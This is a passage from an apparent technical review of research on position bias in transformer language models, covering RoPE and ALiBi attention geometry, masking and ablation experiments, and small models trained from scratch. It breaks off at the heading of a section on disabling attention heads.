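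The measured curves were often U-shaped and depended little on the method of measurement. Deleting each token's vector and recording the change in the output gave similar curves, for which the theory's average error was 0.10. The theory also fit the curves at 2,048 tokens, with errors of 0.04 to 0.16, although the fixed half share did almost as well for some models, such as BLOOM-7B, where the errors were 0.15 and 0.14.

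In a stronger test, they multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how influence would shift. All 24 predictions for six models got the direction right, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. When they used 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, the last 26 tokens gained 2.2 percentage points of influence instead of the predicted 5.3, and the first 26 lost 1.2 points instead of 1.6.

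Chowdhury objects that these predictions use attention shares measured in trained models, so they cannot separate the effect of the architecture from what the models learned. The objection applies even more to the models with RoPE, because Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured their average attention pattern. Five of the ten models use ALiBi, a method that subtracts a fixed penalty for each token of distance. Their predicted attention pattern includes only the mask and these penalties, and the fit was about as good. This is the best evidence that the average curve can be explained without the content of a text, although each layer's attention share still comes from training.

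### Why influence is not retrieval accuracy

An untrained Qwen2-0.5B has a U-shaped influence curve, but it cannot answer a question no matter where the evidence is. Chowdhury, like Herasimchyk and colleagues, acknowledges not having connected influence to retrieval accuracy. The two measures could differ for several reasons.

These measurements record only the size of a passage's influence, so a passage that pushes the model towards a wrong answer counts as much as one that pushes it towards the right answer. Different measures of sensitivity can also give different results. When Huan and Yuan adjusted their simulation to even out how visible each position was across all layers, the response of the final output remained uneven, at 2.82 for the start, 0.67 for the middle and 0.18 for the end.

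The theories also describe average attention, whereas retrieval depends on a few heads that respond to content. A head can make up for a hundredfold disadvantage in weight by scoring the evidence 4.6 points higher, because *e*^4.6 is about 100. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, the evidence scored more than 4.6 points above harmless filler but less than 4.6 points above related passages. A built-in bias of that size might therefore do no harm among filler but cause errors among related passages. This comparison is rough because influence builds up over many layers and does not translate directly into the weight in one head.

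Some of the accuracy results do not fit the theories. Llama-2-7B showed recency without primacy in the original document test, although a stack of 32 layers should favour the start. Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage of the start collapsed as the context window filled up, but none of these theories includes a window limit. Further training greatly reduced Mistral-7B's loss of accuracy in the middle without changing its mask or residual stream. Wu and colleagues' small networks even learned to favour the middle when their training data rewarded it. The architecture may make some positions harder to use, but training can compensate for this.

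*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that attention weights and accuracy varied with position in much the same way in a lookup task with 50 pairs. The researchers traced the attention pattern partly to the causal mask and partly to components of the tokens' vectors that rise or fall steadily with position. They conclude that biased attention causes much of the bias in accuracy. The similarity between the two patterns is weak evidence for this by itself, because low attention may accompany low accuracy without causing it.

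### What this means for local heads

Untrained models already have a U-shaped influence curve, so local heads are not needed to produce one. They could still shape the curve in trained models, where they are an obvious candidate explanation for the broader advantage of the end. The good fit to the ten trained models is consistent with this, because Herasimchyk and colleagues average attention over all the heads in a layer, including any local ones. In the ALiBi models, the heads with the steepest distance penalties are local by design.

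Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, removing a preference for nearby tokens cannot reduce the combined influence of the first *k* tokens, for any *k*. Weakening local heads should therefore shift influence away from the end of the context, but the start could gain more than the middle, which would deepen the dip relative to the start.

In their scaling experiment, weakening all attention by a fifth moved influence towards the end of the input, because more of each token's vector then bypassed attention. Weakening local heads could have the same side effect, which would partly hide any benefit to distant text. Such a test therefore has to control for this effect, and the matched controls that Huang recommends would reveal it.

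## What makes a single head favour nearby tokens

The theories in the previous section either assume a preference for nearby tokens or derive it from features that all heads share. Within a single head, the preference has to arise in the attention scores. The position encoding makes those scores vary with distance, and training determines how much the head relies on that variation.

### How RoPE makes scores depend on distance

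RoPE splits a head's query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns every arrow by an angle proportional to its token's position. The angle between a query's arrow and a key's arrow therefore changes only with the distance between the two tokens. At a distance of *m* tokens, the score is

$$s(m)=\sum_{n=0}^{h-1} A_n\cos(m\,\omega_n+\varphi_n),\qquad \omega_n=B^{-n/h}$$

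Here *h* is the number of pairs, $A_n$ is the product of the two arrows' lengths in pair *n* (after the usual scaling), and $\varphi_n$ is the angle between them before RoPE turns them. $A_n$ and $\varphi_n$ depend on the tokens' content and the head's learned matrices. The speed $\omega_n$, in radians per token, depends only on the pair and on a constant *B*, called the base. RoPE's original base is 10,000, and Llama 3 uses 500,000. The table shows how many tokens a pair needs for a full turn in a head with 128 dimensions, or 64 pairs.

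| Pair | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (fastest) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 17th | 63 | 167 |
| 33rd | 628 | 4,443 |
| 49th | 6,283 | 118,000 |
| 64th (slowest) | 54,000 | 2.6 million |

### Fast pairs and the previous token

A head that attends to the previous token needs an attention score that peaks at a distance of 1. The score can peak there if the query and key start at angles that line up after exactly one token of rotation.

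Suppose a head does this in the fastest pair, which turns 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, with a strength *A* of 5. The score is 5 at a distance of 1 and 2.7 at distances of 0 and 2. But the pair almost completes a full turn after six more tokens, so the score at a distance of 7 is 4.8. If the head uses the next three pairs in the same way, the score becomes 20 at a distance of 1, 13.6 at 0 and 2, and only 2.4 at 7, where the four pairs no longer line up. The previous token now contributes about 600 times as much to the softmax sum as each of the tokens next to it.

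*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a head with RoPE can make this pattern as sharp as needed for any fixed context length. It also shows, using a text that repeats a token, that a head without position encoding cannot. The RoPE construction requires nearly the same query and key at every position, so the head ignores content.

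Barbero and colleagues found similar heads in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. One head in the first layer attends to the previous token and another to the current one, and both rely heavily on the fastest pairs. A third head, which uses both position and content, attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the first token in the context. They think that its fast pairs detect the apostrophe's position, while a band of slow pairs directs attention to the first token. They inferred these roles from the sizes of queries and keys and did not test them by changing the pairs.

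### Slow pairs and distant matches

To find a passage anywhere in a long text, a head needs a score that stays high at any distance, which slowly rotating pairs make possible. With a base of 10,000, a query and key that line up in the slowest pair keep 99 percent of their score at a distance of 1,000 tokens and 84 percent at 5,000. In the fastest pair, the score swings between its highest and lowest values every few tokens.

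In every layer of Gemma 7B, queries and keys are largest in the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, although the first and last layers also use the fast pairs. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, show no such pattern, so the rotation is probably why the model uses the fast pairs less. A pair's size only limits how much it can contribute to an attention score, and its actual contribution may be smaller.

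In a context of 128,000 tokens with a base of 10,000, even the slowest-rotating pairs complete about two turns, so irrelevant text could line up with a query just because of its distance. A larger base reduces this risk.

Barbero and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441, while a model without position encoding had a perplexity of 4.859. This is causal evidence about predicting text in contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, but not about retrieving facts from them.

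### Does RoPE make attention fade with distance?

*RoFormer: Enhanced Transformer with Rotary Position Embedding* argued that RoPE favours nearby tokens, and many later papers repeat the claim. If a query and key line up in all 64 pairs of dimensions at a distance of 0, the pairs that rotate fastest fall out of line first as the distance grows. With a base of 10,000, 13 pairs have turned by more than a quarter of a circle at 10 tokens, 29 at 100 tokens and 45 at 1,000. Those pairs no longer reliably raise the score, so the total tends to fall.

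The formal argument, which *CoCA* (2023) restates, shows only that an upper limit on the absolute value of the score falls with distance. A score far below the limit can still rise with distance, and a token with a strongly negative score nearby could score higher farther away.

Barbero and colleagues object that the argument assumes the query and key are already aligned. They prove that for any query and any distance, some key has its highest score at exactly that distance. They also prove that the average score for random queries and keys is zero at every distance. A misaligned query and key can also become aligned as the distance grows. If they point in opposite directions in the slowest-rotating pair, they have the lowest possible score at a distance of 0 and the highest at about 27,000 tokens.

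These results show that RoPE doesn't force attention to fade with distance, but fading could still affect retrieval. A retrieval head finds evidence when its query and key line up, and in that case distance does lower the score. How much the score falls depends on which dimension pairs produce the match.

Suppose the match adds 10 points to the attention score, all from the slowest-rotating pair. With a base of 10,000, the match loses 1.6 points at a distance of 5,000 tokens and 6 points at 10,000. In a 10,000-token context, evidence in the middle would contribute about a fifth as much to the softmax sum as the same evidence at the end, and evidence at the start less than 1 percent as much. With a base of 500,000, the loss at 10,000 tokens is only 0.003 points. RoPE can therefore produce recency bias even in a head that reads distant text, but a head can avoid nearly all of this effect by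 using slow enough pairs.

In their theory of stacked layers, Wu and colleagues analysed RoPE with a single pair of dimensions that rotates slowly. Rotating the pair faster made attention fade more strongly with distance and moved the point of greatest influence closer to the end of the context.

### ALiBi builds in a distance penalty

ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE, lowers every score in proportion to distance. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced it to help models handle texts longer than those they trained on. If *q* is the query and *k* the key, the score at a distance of *m* tokens is

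$$s(m)=q\cdot k-\lambda m$$

The slope λ differs between heads and stays fixed during training. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256.

| Slope | Distance that halves a token's contribution to the softmax sum | Penalty at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 tokens | 500 points |
| 1/16 | 11 tokens | 62.5 points |
| 1/256 | 177 tokens | 3.9 points |

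The head with the steepest slope effectively cannot attend to distant text, since no realistic match could make up for a 500-point penalty. The head with the shallowest slope can attend to evidence 1,000 tokens away if it matches well, but at 10,000 tokens its penalty is also large, at 39 points. In a RoPE model, by contrast, training determines which heads will be local.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model using ALiBi and trained on 1,024-token texts predicted 2,048-token texts as well as a model trained at that length with an older position encoding. This suggests that a model can strongly favour nearby text and still predict the next word well, but not that this preference is harmless for retrieval.

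Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, tested whether giving heads different slopes helps. They trained models with two layers of four heads each and used the models' predictions to estimate how long people would take to read each word, since people tend to read unexpected words more slowly. The table shows how much each model improved the fit to human reading times, in log-likelihood.

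| Model | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|
| RoPE, no distance penalty | 2,149 |
| RoPE, with mixed ALiBi slopes added after training | 2,088 |
| ALiBi from the start of training, best single slope | 2,288 |
| ALiBi from the start of training, mixed slopes | 2,553 |

In the model with mixed slopes, the steeper heads attended more to links between verbs and their subjects or objects, which are usually close together. Pronouns are often farther from the words they refer to, and the second-layer head that attended most to those links had a shallower slope of 1/16. The comparison of trained models is causal evidence that mixed slopes improve the fit to reading times. The relationship between slope and grammar is only observational, but it is consistent with the idea that heads with different attention ranges serve different functions.

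Training with the penalty improved the fit, but adding it after training made the fit slightly worse. Changing the position term in a trained model can therefore worsen the fit simply because the model wasn't trained with that change. This complicates any test that removes a head's recency bias after training.

### Masking fast and slow dimensions

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested the fast and slow pairs directly. They used the original 20-document task and selected heads in which the question and answer gave the instructions and documents a combined attention score above 0.5, excluding the first token. In those heads, they set 16 or 32 of the query's 128 dimensions to zero. The table gives percent accuracy with 16 dimensions set to zero.

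| Model | Masked dimensions | Answer in 1st document | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| | Fastest 16 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 50.3 |
| | Slowest 16 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 59.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| | Fastest 16 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| | Slowest 16 | 42.2 | 40.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| | Fastest 16 | 63.8 | 59.0 | 61.1 |
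| | Slowest 16 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

Masking the slowest dimensions gave Llama a severe recency effect. It could still answer from the last document but seldom from the first or tenth. OLMo showed a milder version of the same pattern, while Qwen did badly at every position. These results are causal evidence that heads that attend to distant text depend on their slow dimensions.

The slow dimensions connect distant tokens, but they also matter in short texts. Masking 16 of them cut Llama's accuracy on short school maths problems from 59.7 to 0.9 percent.

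If the fast dimensions made heads that read distant text neglect the middle of the context, masking those dimensions should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the middle and the ends. Instead, the dip in the middle deepened slightly in OLMo and Qwen, which had U-shaped accuracy curves. The gap between the first and tenth documents grew from 5.9 to 7.3 points in OLMo and from 3.3 to 4.8 in Qwen, while Llama's remained about 7 points. The fast dimensions of these heads are therefore an unlikely cause of the lost-in-the-middle effect. Chiang and Yogatama did not mask the fast dimensions of local heads, so local heads may still cause it.

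### Controls for the masking test

Chiang and Yogatama did not compare their results with masking random dimensions or other heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, added both controls. The model had to find a random five-character passphrase in 4,096-token contexts taken from books. Bayram zeroed dimensions in the 30 heads of OLMo-2-7B that most consistently attended to the passphrase. The model was always correct when no dimensions were zeroed.

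| Dimensions zeroed per head | Accuracy: slowest dimensions | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions in the same heads had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads from the same layers. The damage therefore depends on both the heads and the dimensions, not just on removing part of the model.

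Bayram found the same direction of effect in five models from four families. Altering half of each model's retrieval heads reduced accuracy by 12.5 to 72 points. These drops are hard to compare because the method of detecting retrieval heads worked better in some models than in others. In Mistral-7B, altering other heads at first reduced accuracy more than altering the heads identified as retrieval heads. When Bayram used a stricter detection method, altering the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to zero, and altering other heads had no effect.

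Bayram concludes that the slow dimensions matter because they encode position over long distances. Barbero and colleagues' explanation, that these dimensions carry content, fits this experiment better. OLMo-2 has a base of 500,000, so the eight pairs that make up its 16 slowest dimensions turn by at most 2.4 degrees over 4,096 tokens. These dimensions carry almost no information about a token's position, but they can match a query to a key nearly equally well at any distance.

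Bayram also asked whether a larger base prevents retrieval heads from forming. Llama-2-7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads, and Llama-3.1-8B, with a base of 500,000, had 47. Among the four models tested, those with larger bases did not have fewer retrieval heads, but the models also differed in training data and design.

### Fast pairs as a source of noise

Fast pairs can disrupt matching without creating a preference for nearby text. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that over long distances the combined contribution of the fast pairs behaves much like random noise with an average near zero. This noise can change which of two tokens scores higher. Suppose the slow pairs give the evidence a score 1 point higher than a competing token's, and the fast pairs add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the difference. If both tokens were at the same distance,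 the competitor would score higher at about 31 percent of distances.

Such noise favours some distances over others, but it doesn't favour nearby tokens in general. It could make retrieval less reliable throughout a long context without producing a recency bias or a U-shape.

The fast pairs that cause this noise also help the head tell neighbouring positions apart. If they are too weak, moving a key by one token barely changes its score, and the head may confuse adjacent items. Wu, Du and Peng therefore weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation for some tasks and strengthened them for others, based on measurements of the model's queries and keys. Those measurements mostly favoured weaker fast pairs for reasoning and stronger ones for looking up one item among several.

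The researchers applied these changes to selected heads in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 49 task settings. Accuracy rose in 63 percent of the settings for Qwen, by up to 20 points, and in 65 percent for Llama, by up to 25 points. The changes affected accuracy, but the reported gains probably overstate the benefit because the researchers tried several adjustments on the same examples and reported the best. They also selected heads for their sensitivity to the task, not for reading nearby text, so the gains are not evidence that local heads had been suppressing distant content.

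### Reducing the position term directly

Yu and Ananiadou ran an earlier test of the effect of position itself in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J, which both use RoPE, prompts with four example sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" and a fifth sentence to label. Models often favour the labels of the most recent examples, so reordering the examples can change the answer.

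In each model, the researchers identified 12 heads that strongly affected the choice of label. They reduced the position term in those heads, recalculated the heads' outputs and added them directly to the model's final vector. They then compared four orders of the examples on five datasets and measured how much order mattered by the standard deviation across orders.

| Model | Fall in variation of attention | Fall in variation of accuracy |
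|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 40.1% | 23.4% |
| GPT-J | 37.7% | 10.6% |

This is causal evidence that position contributes to the effect of example order, but most of the effect on accuracy remained. In Llama, the standard deviation fell from about 31 to 24 percentage points. Yu and Ananiadou suspect that earlier layers account for much of the rest, because the final position may already hold more information from recent examples before these 12 heads operate.

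Accuracy would also vary with order if the model preferred the first examples, so the measure is not specific to recency. The prompts were short, and the model had to choose between two labels, so the result may not apply to finding a fact in the middle of a long document. The later masking tests used longer contexts, but they deleted parts of the query, which removed information about content as well as position.

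### Recency without position embeddings

An attention head can favour later tokens even without position embeddings. Farrell's blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* studied a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. In each 13-token sequence, one token appeared twice, followed by a different token each time, and then appeared again at the end. The model's induction head could use either earlier occurrence to predict the next token.

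When both occurrences were far from the end, the model gave the two possible continuations about the same probability. When the second occurrence was within four tokens of the end, the model favoured the continuation that had followed that occurrence. Over 48 random tokens, the induction head's average attention also rose towards the end of the sequence.

Farrell then removed the position embeddings and disabled seven of the eight heads in the first layer. Average attention still rose towards the end, so the induction head's preference for later tokens does not require position embeddings, at least on random text. Farrell measured only attention in this test, so the result does not show how much of the model's preference for the later continuation would remain.

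Farrell tentatively attributes the trend to the effect behind Kim and colleagues' LayerNorm result, which is that the average of unrelated vectors gets shorter as more are included. If a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly, it averages two value vectors at position 2 and 50 at position 50. The induction head's keys depend on these averages, so its scores could change with position.

This mechanism would do little to distinguish the middle of a long document from its end. The average of *n* unrelated vectors of equal length is about 1/√*n* times as long as one of them. Its relative length falls from 0.71 at position 2 to 0.14 at position 50, but only from 0.014 at position 5,000 to 0.010 at position 10,000. Unless a later step magnifies that small difference, the averaging would mainly distinguish the first few dozen tokens from everything after them.

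## Small models trained from scratch

Researchers rarely know how often information from the start, middle or end of the context helped a commercial model predict its training text. If they train a small model themselves, they can choose where the useful information appears and see what position bias develops.

### Learning to recall lists

*Lost in the Middle* (2025), by Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, shares its title with the original paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. Salvatore's team trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights on two tasks from research on human memory, using 100,000 lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model writes out the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In the running span task, it writes only the last *n* items, where *n* is a random number from 1 to 7. The last item is part of every answer, the seventh from last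 is part of one answer in seven, and the first 57 are never needed. A third set of models learned to do both, writing the last few items and then the whole list.

| Training task | GPT-2 Small and Large | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list | Nearly perfect recall, usually starting with the first item | The same |
| Last 1 to 7 items | Better recall of items nearer the end | The same |
| Both | U-shaped recall of the whole list | Nearly perfect recall, starting from either end |

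The primacy effect in free recall therefore mostly reflects the order in which the models recalled items. They began with the first item and tended to work forwards, but they recalled the middle of the list almost as accurately as the start. Only the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks were clearly less accurate in the middle. Those models wrote the last few items just before they began the whole list, which may have made those items easier to recall again.

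Salvatore and colleagues also tried a task closer to ordinary text prediction. The model read a list of 64 symbols, then saw a short excerpt from it and had to fill in the symbols that came next. All three models did this almost perfectly, whether the excerpts came equally from all positions or mostly from the end. When each trial included one excerpt of each kind, the GPT-2 models had a pronounced U-shaped accuracy curve and Llama had a slight one. The GPT-2 models could learn to use the middle, since they did so when training weighted all positions equally, but their accuracy there dipped when the combined task gave extra weight to the end.

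### Which kinds of model favour the start

To find out where primacy comes from, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and updates a fixed-size state, recalled the first items almost perfectly and usually began its recall with the first one. T5, an encoder-decoder model that reads in both directions, recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to begin its recall at any of them. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that primacy arises when a model needs the whole list but processes it in one direction.

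However, the two models differ in much more than reading direction. The state-space models that Behera and colleagues tested also read in one direction, but they showed recency without primacy.

Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the causal mask. Their networks read eight items, each with a label, and then had to label a final item that matched one of the eight. In the tests, the same item appeared at two positions, and the researchers switched which of the two had the correct label, so any difference in accuracy came from position rather than content. Without position encoding, a two-layer network with the mask was biased towards the first position, while one without the mask was not.

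### Several causes are sufficient

These experiments show that certain conditions are enough to produce a U-shaped accuracy curve. If a model trained on a mix of two tasks has this curve and the same model trained on either task alone does not, the mixture caused the U-shape in that model. Large pretrained models may have a U-shaped curve for a different reason. Testing whether the cause is the same would require measuring how often predicting their training texts requires information from each part of the context, and then checking whether a different mix changes the curve.

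Such evidence is needed because quite different conditions also produce a U-shaped curve. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on data with answers at both ends of the input, the curve appeared only if the model had a position encoding. Without one, networks with a causal mask learned a bias toward the start but not the end. Training with the answer always in the same position, whether first, middle or last, did not produce a U-shaped curve.

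In *Sparse attention 7*, Ziming Liu (2026) trained models to copy the token at one fixed position in a sequence of ten random tokens, with a separate model for each position. The models had only attention layers and no position encoding. Those with two or three layers learned to copy the first and last tokens but not the ones between, even when trained specifically on those positions. When Liu added a residual stream and feed-forward networks, which real transformers have, the broad region of failure disappeared and the errors became uneven instead. The task also requires the model to identify a position, whereas a question about a document usually requires it to recognise content.

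Architecture and training data may also both contribute to the effect, since the influence curve is already U-shaped in the untrained models that Chowdhury measured. Model size may matter too. Llama-3.2 1B had the same training as the GPT-2 models and showed hardly any drop in performance in the middle, although its design also differs from theirs. The results may not apply to long documents, because a list of 64 unrelated nouns has little in common with a 100-page document.

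### Disrupting layers with strong sinks

Salvatore and colleagues suspected that attention sinks help models recall the start of a list. They measured the average share of attention that the first token received from all positions and looked for layers where this share exceeded 0.8. They then applied dropout to the whole attention layer, which sets randomly chosen values to zero.

In free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, most of all for the first item. In the running span task, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Among the models trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape and recalled less at every part of the list, while Llama got worse only near the start. The results were similar but weaker in the fill-in task, where Llama did not get significantly worse when the excerpts came equally from all positions.

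Dropout on a whole layer disrupts every head in it, including any that retrieve list items or read nearby text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the sink or of any single head. A narrower test on GPT-2 Small gives better evidence that the first token matters. Disrupting attention at the first token reduced recall of the whole list, while disrupting it at any other position reduced recall only of the item there and its neighbours.

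The intervention removed the U-shaped recall curve by lowering recall at the ends of the list, without improving it in the middle. This suggests that sinks, or the layers that contain them, support recall over the whole list. It does not suggest that they impair recall in the middle, and the intervention did not test whether local heads do.

### Testing beyond the training length

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, published in September 2026, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin compared four eight-layer models with about a million parameters each. They trained the models on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. Each sequence contained four pairs of symbols among filler, and the model had to give the partner of one symbol. A blind guess would be right 8.3 percent of the time, and a random choice among the four partners in the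 sequence 25 percent.

The first model used ordinary softmax attention. The second added a gate that can shrink a head's output to almost nothing when the head has nothing useful to attend to. The third, a hybrid, replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with linear attention, which stores earlier text in a fixed-size state. The fourth was the same hybrid with attention residuals, which let each layer weight the outputs of earlier blocks of layers instead of taking their plain sum.

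The sink measure is the average share of attention on the first token, counting only softmax layers. The recency gap is accuracy in the last quarter of the context minus accuracy in the first quarter, so a negative gap means the model does better at the start. The largest hidden value is the biggest number in the vectors that enter a layer, averaged over layers.

| Model | Sink, 96 tokens | Largest hidden value, 96 tokens | Accuracy, 96 tokens | Recency gap, 96 tokens | Recency gap, 768 tokens |
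|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.6% | 74.9 | 32.0% | −10.9 points | +15.2 points |
| Softmax with gate | 26.1% | 36.2 | 28.1% | −15.9 points | +0.2 points |
| Hybrid | 18.3% | 97.9 | 6.0% | +1.5 points | −3.2 points |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 20.2% | 38.9 | 5.7% | −1.8 points | −5.5 points |

The hybrids never learned the task, so their recency gaps are uninformative. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the failure to their simplified version of linear attention. The gate and the attention residuals both cut the largest hidden values by more than half, but neither clearly reduced the sink. Three training runs of the plain softmax model gave sinks of 8.9, 40.5 and 45.5 percent, a spread far larger than any difference between architectures.

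The gate may have failed because the models trained too briefly to learn to close it. Its average setting was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is fully open. In a 15-billion-parameter model studied by Qiu and colleagues, the average was 0.12, and the gate cut attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent.

In the clearest result, Rizwan and colleagues trained the softmax model only on the final answer, instead of also on predicting every token. The sink fell from 31.6 to 4.9 percent, while accuracy was 33.3 percent instead of 32.0. A strong sink was therefore not necessary for the limited retrieval the model achieved. However, accuracy was only slightly above the 25 percent that a model could get without matching the pair. The result is also hard to compare with the sink experiment by Salvatore and colleagues, which disrupted models after training.

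The softmax model did better at the start of the context when tested at its training length, but better at the end when the context was eight times as long. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on the nearest text when the context is longer than any it trained on. Veseli and colleagues similarly found that the start loses its advantage as the context window fills up. But the reversal is uncertain, because the recency gap at 96 tokens had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across three runs, which is larger than the gap itself. The gap was also only +1.0 at 384 tokens, so it did not grow steadily with length.

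Accuracy can also be U-shaped when the recency gap is near zero. At 768 tokens, the gated model's accuracy was 35.7, 25.7, 29.8 and 35.9 percent from the first quarter of the context to the last. Rizwan and colleagues argue that sinks and position bias are separate problems, partly because this model had a smaller sink than the plain one but a steeper rise in accuracy towards the end. Measurements by tenths of the context show such a rise, from about 22 to 50 percent, but the figures by quarter do not, so this comparison only weakly supports their argument.

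### Models with recency built in

Other researchers build a preference for nearby text into the architecture and measure its effects. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 350 million parameters, alternating local and global attention layers. Heads in the local layers can read only a fixed window of recent tokens, while heads in the global layers can read the full context but have no position encoding.

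The global heads came to favour nearby text anyway. A local head that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens averages nearly the same tokens at neighbouring positions. Positions one token apart share 63 of the 64, positions 32 apart share half, and positions 64 apart share none. Nearby positions therefore get similar vectors, and a global head can learn queries and keys that give similar vectors higher scores. The global heads' scores hardly depended on distance before training, but the preference for nearby tokens appeared early in training.

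In this way, local attention in one layer can create a recency bias in heads that could attend to distant text. Smaller windows made nearby vectors more alike, and models with smaller windows also predicted text better. The effect on the global heads was less consistent, since their preference for nearby tokens varied little with window size when the local layers used RoPE. Dawes and colleagues compared the windows on text prediction, so their results don't show whether a smaller window makes distant facts harder to retrieve.

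*Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, Nikishin and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval in models with a forget gate, which computes a number between 0 and 1 for each token and head. An earlier token's contribution to the softmax sum is multiplied by all the gate values since that token. A token 1,000 positions back keeps about 0.004 percent of its contribution if every value is 0.99, and 90 percent if every value is 0.9999. Because the values depend on the text, a head can attend locally in one passage and far back in another. After training, some heads were strongly local and others spread their attention over the whole context.

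With 760 million parameters and a training length of 16,384 tokens, these models retrieved a needle with almost perfect accuracy from anywhere within that length. Ordinary transformers trained on the same data sometimes failed the standard version of this needle test. On 14 harder long-context tasks, the two designs did about equally well. A model can therefore have a built-in recency bias and many local heads without losing distant facts, at least when the facts are easy to recognise. This is evidence against the idea that local heads necessarily make distant content harder to use, though a head with a fixed bias might do more harm than one that can adjust its gate.

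### Recency as an adaptation to text

Salvatore and colleagues argue that recency bias is a sensible adaptation rather than a flaw. They draw on research by the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues, who found that the rate at which people forget matches patterns in news articles, emails and social media posts, where recent information is more likely to come up again. If recent words are also the most useful for predicting the next one, training should produce attention heads that attend to them.

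*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) hypothesizes that, for most sequences, a language model can predict the next token confidently and correctly from a short stretch of the preceding text. The minimal context length is the shortest stretch that allows this, and the paper uses 32 tokens as the dividing line between short and long.

In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested whether a recency bias helps a model learn. They trained small GPT-2-style models on 10 million words, mostly speech and text suitable for children, and reduced attention weights more for more distant tokens. When the reduction began with the nearest tokens, prediction became slightly worse and the models made spelling errors, apparently because they lost track of the pieces of a word. When the most recent 5 or 10 tokens kept their full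 weight, prediction improved.

The improvement was small, about the size of the difference between two training runs with different random seeds, but it was consistent when Thamma and Heilbron compared models with the same seed. Models trained on 10 million words gained 1.0 percentage point in accuracy on a grammar test, and those trained on 100 million words gained 2.3 points. The gains included subject-verb agreement, which usually depends on nearby words.

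Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit of a recency bias to fade in models trained on billions of words, which can learn from the data that most useful words are close. The forget gate's advantage over ordinary attention did shrink when Lin and colleagues increased model size and training data together, but it grew with the length of the training texts. Results from Mistry and colleagues' GPT-2 models suggest that recency may not help at all in some heads.

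If position bias is an adaptation to training data, changing where the useful information appears in that data should change the bias. Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested this in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* by further training eight pretrained models as retrievers, which turn documents and queries into vectors and rank the documents by similarity to the query. Each training set had about 41,000 queries, and the sets differed in where the answers appeared in the documents: all in the first third, all in the middle third, all in the last third, or spread evenly.

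In all eight models, the retriever did best at the positions its training had emphasised, even when the original model had the opposite bias. Training that emphasised all positions equally reduced position sensitivity by 56 to 87 percent. GPT-2-medium's score at its worst position was 59 percent below its best after training on early answers, but only 8 percent below after the balanced training. These retrievers rank documents instead of answering questions about them, so the result may not apply to the lost-in-the-middle effect. But it does show that later training can largely override a pretrained model's existing bias.

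The adaptation account explains recency better than it explains the loss in the middle. It needs a separate source of primacy, and Wu and colleagues note that nobody has established which positions natural text favours. A recency bias that helps with most next-word predictions can also hurt the minority that need distant information. *Short-Context Dominance* suggests that this happens because the bias pushes models towards common words that fit the nearby text.

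## Experiments that disable heads to see which ones retrieval needs

To identify which heads an existing model uses to find a fact, researchers disable some of them and measure how much worse the model retrieves. Training small models can't identify these heads, though it shows what can produce a position bias. Most disabling experiments target heads that read distant text. A few instead restrict heads that read nearby text, which comes closer to testing whether those heads limit the model's use of distant text.

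### Ways to disable a head

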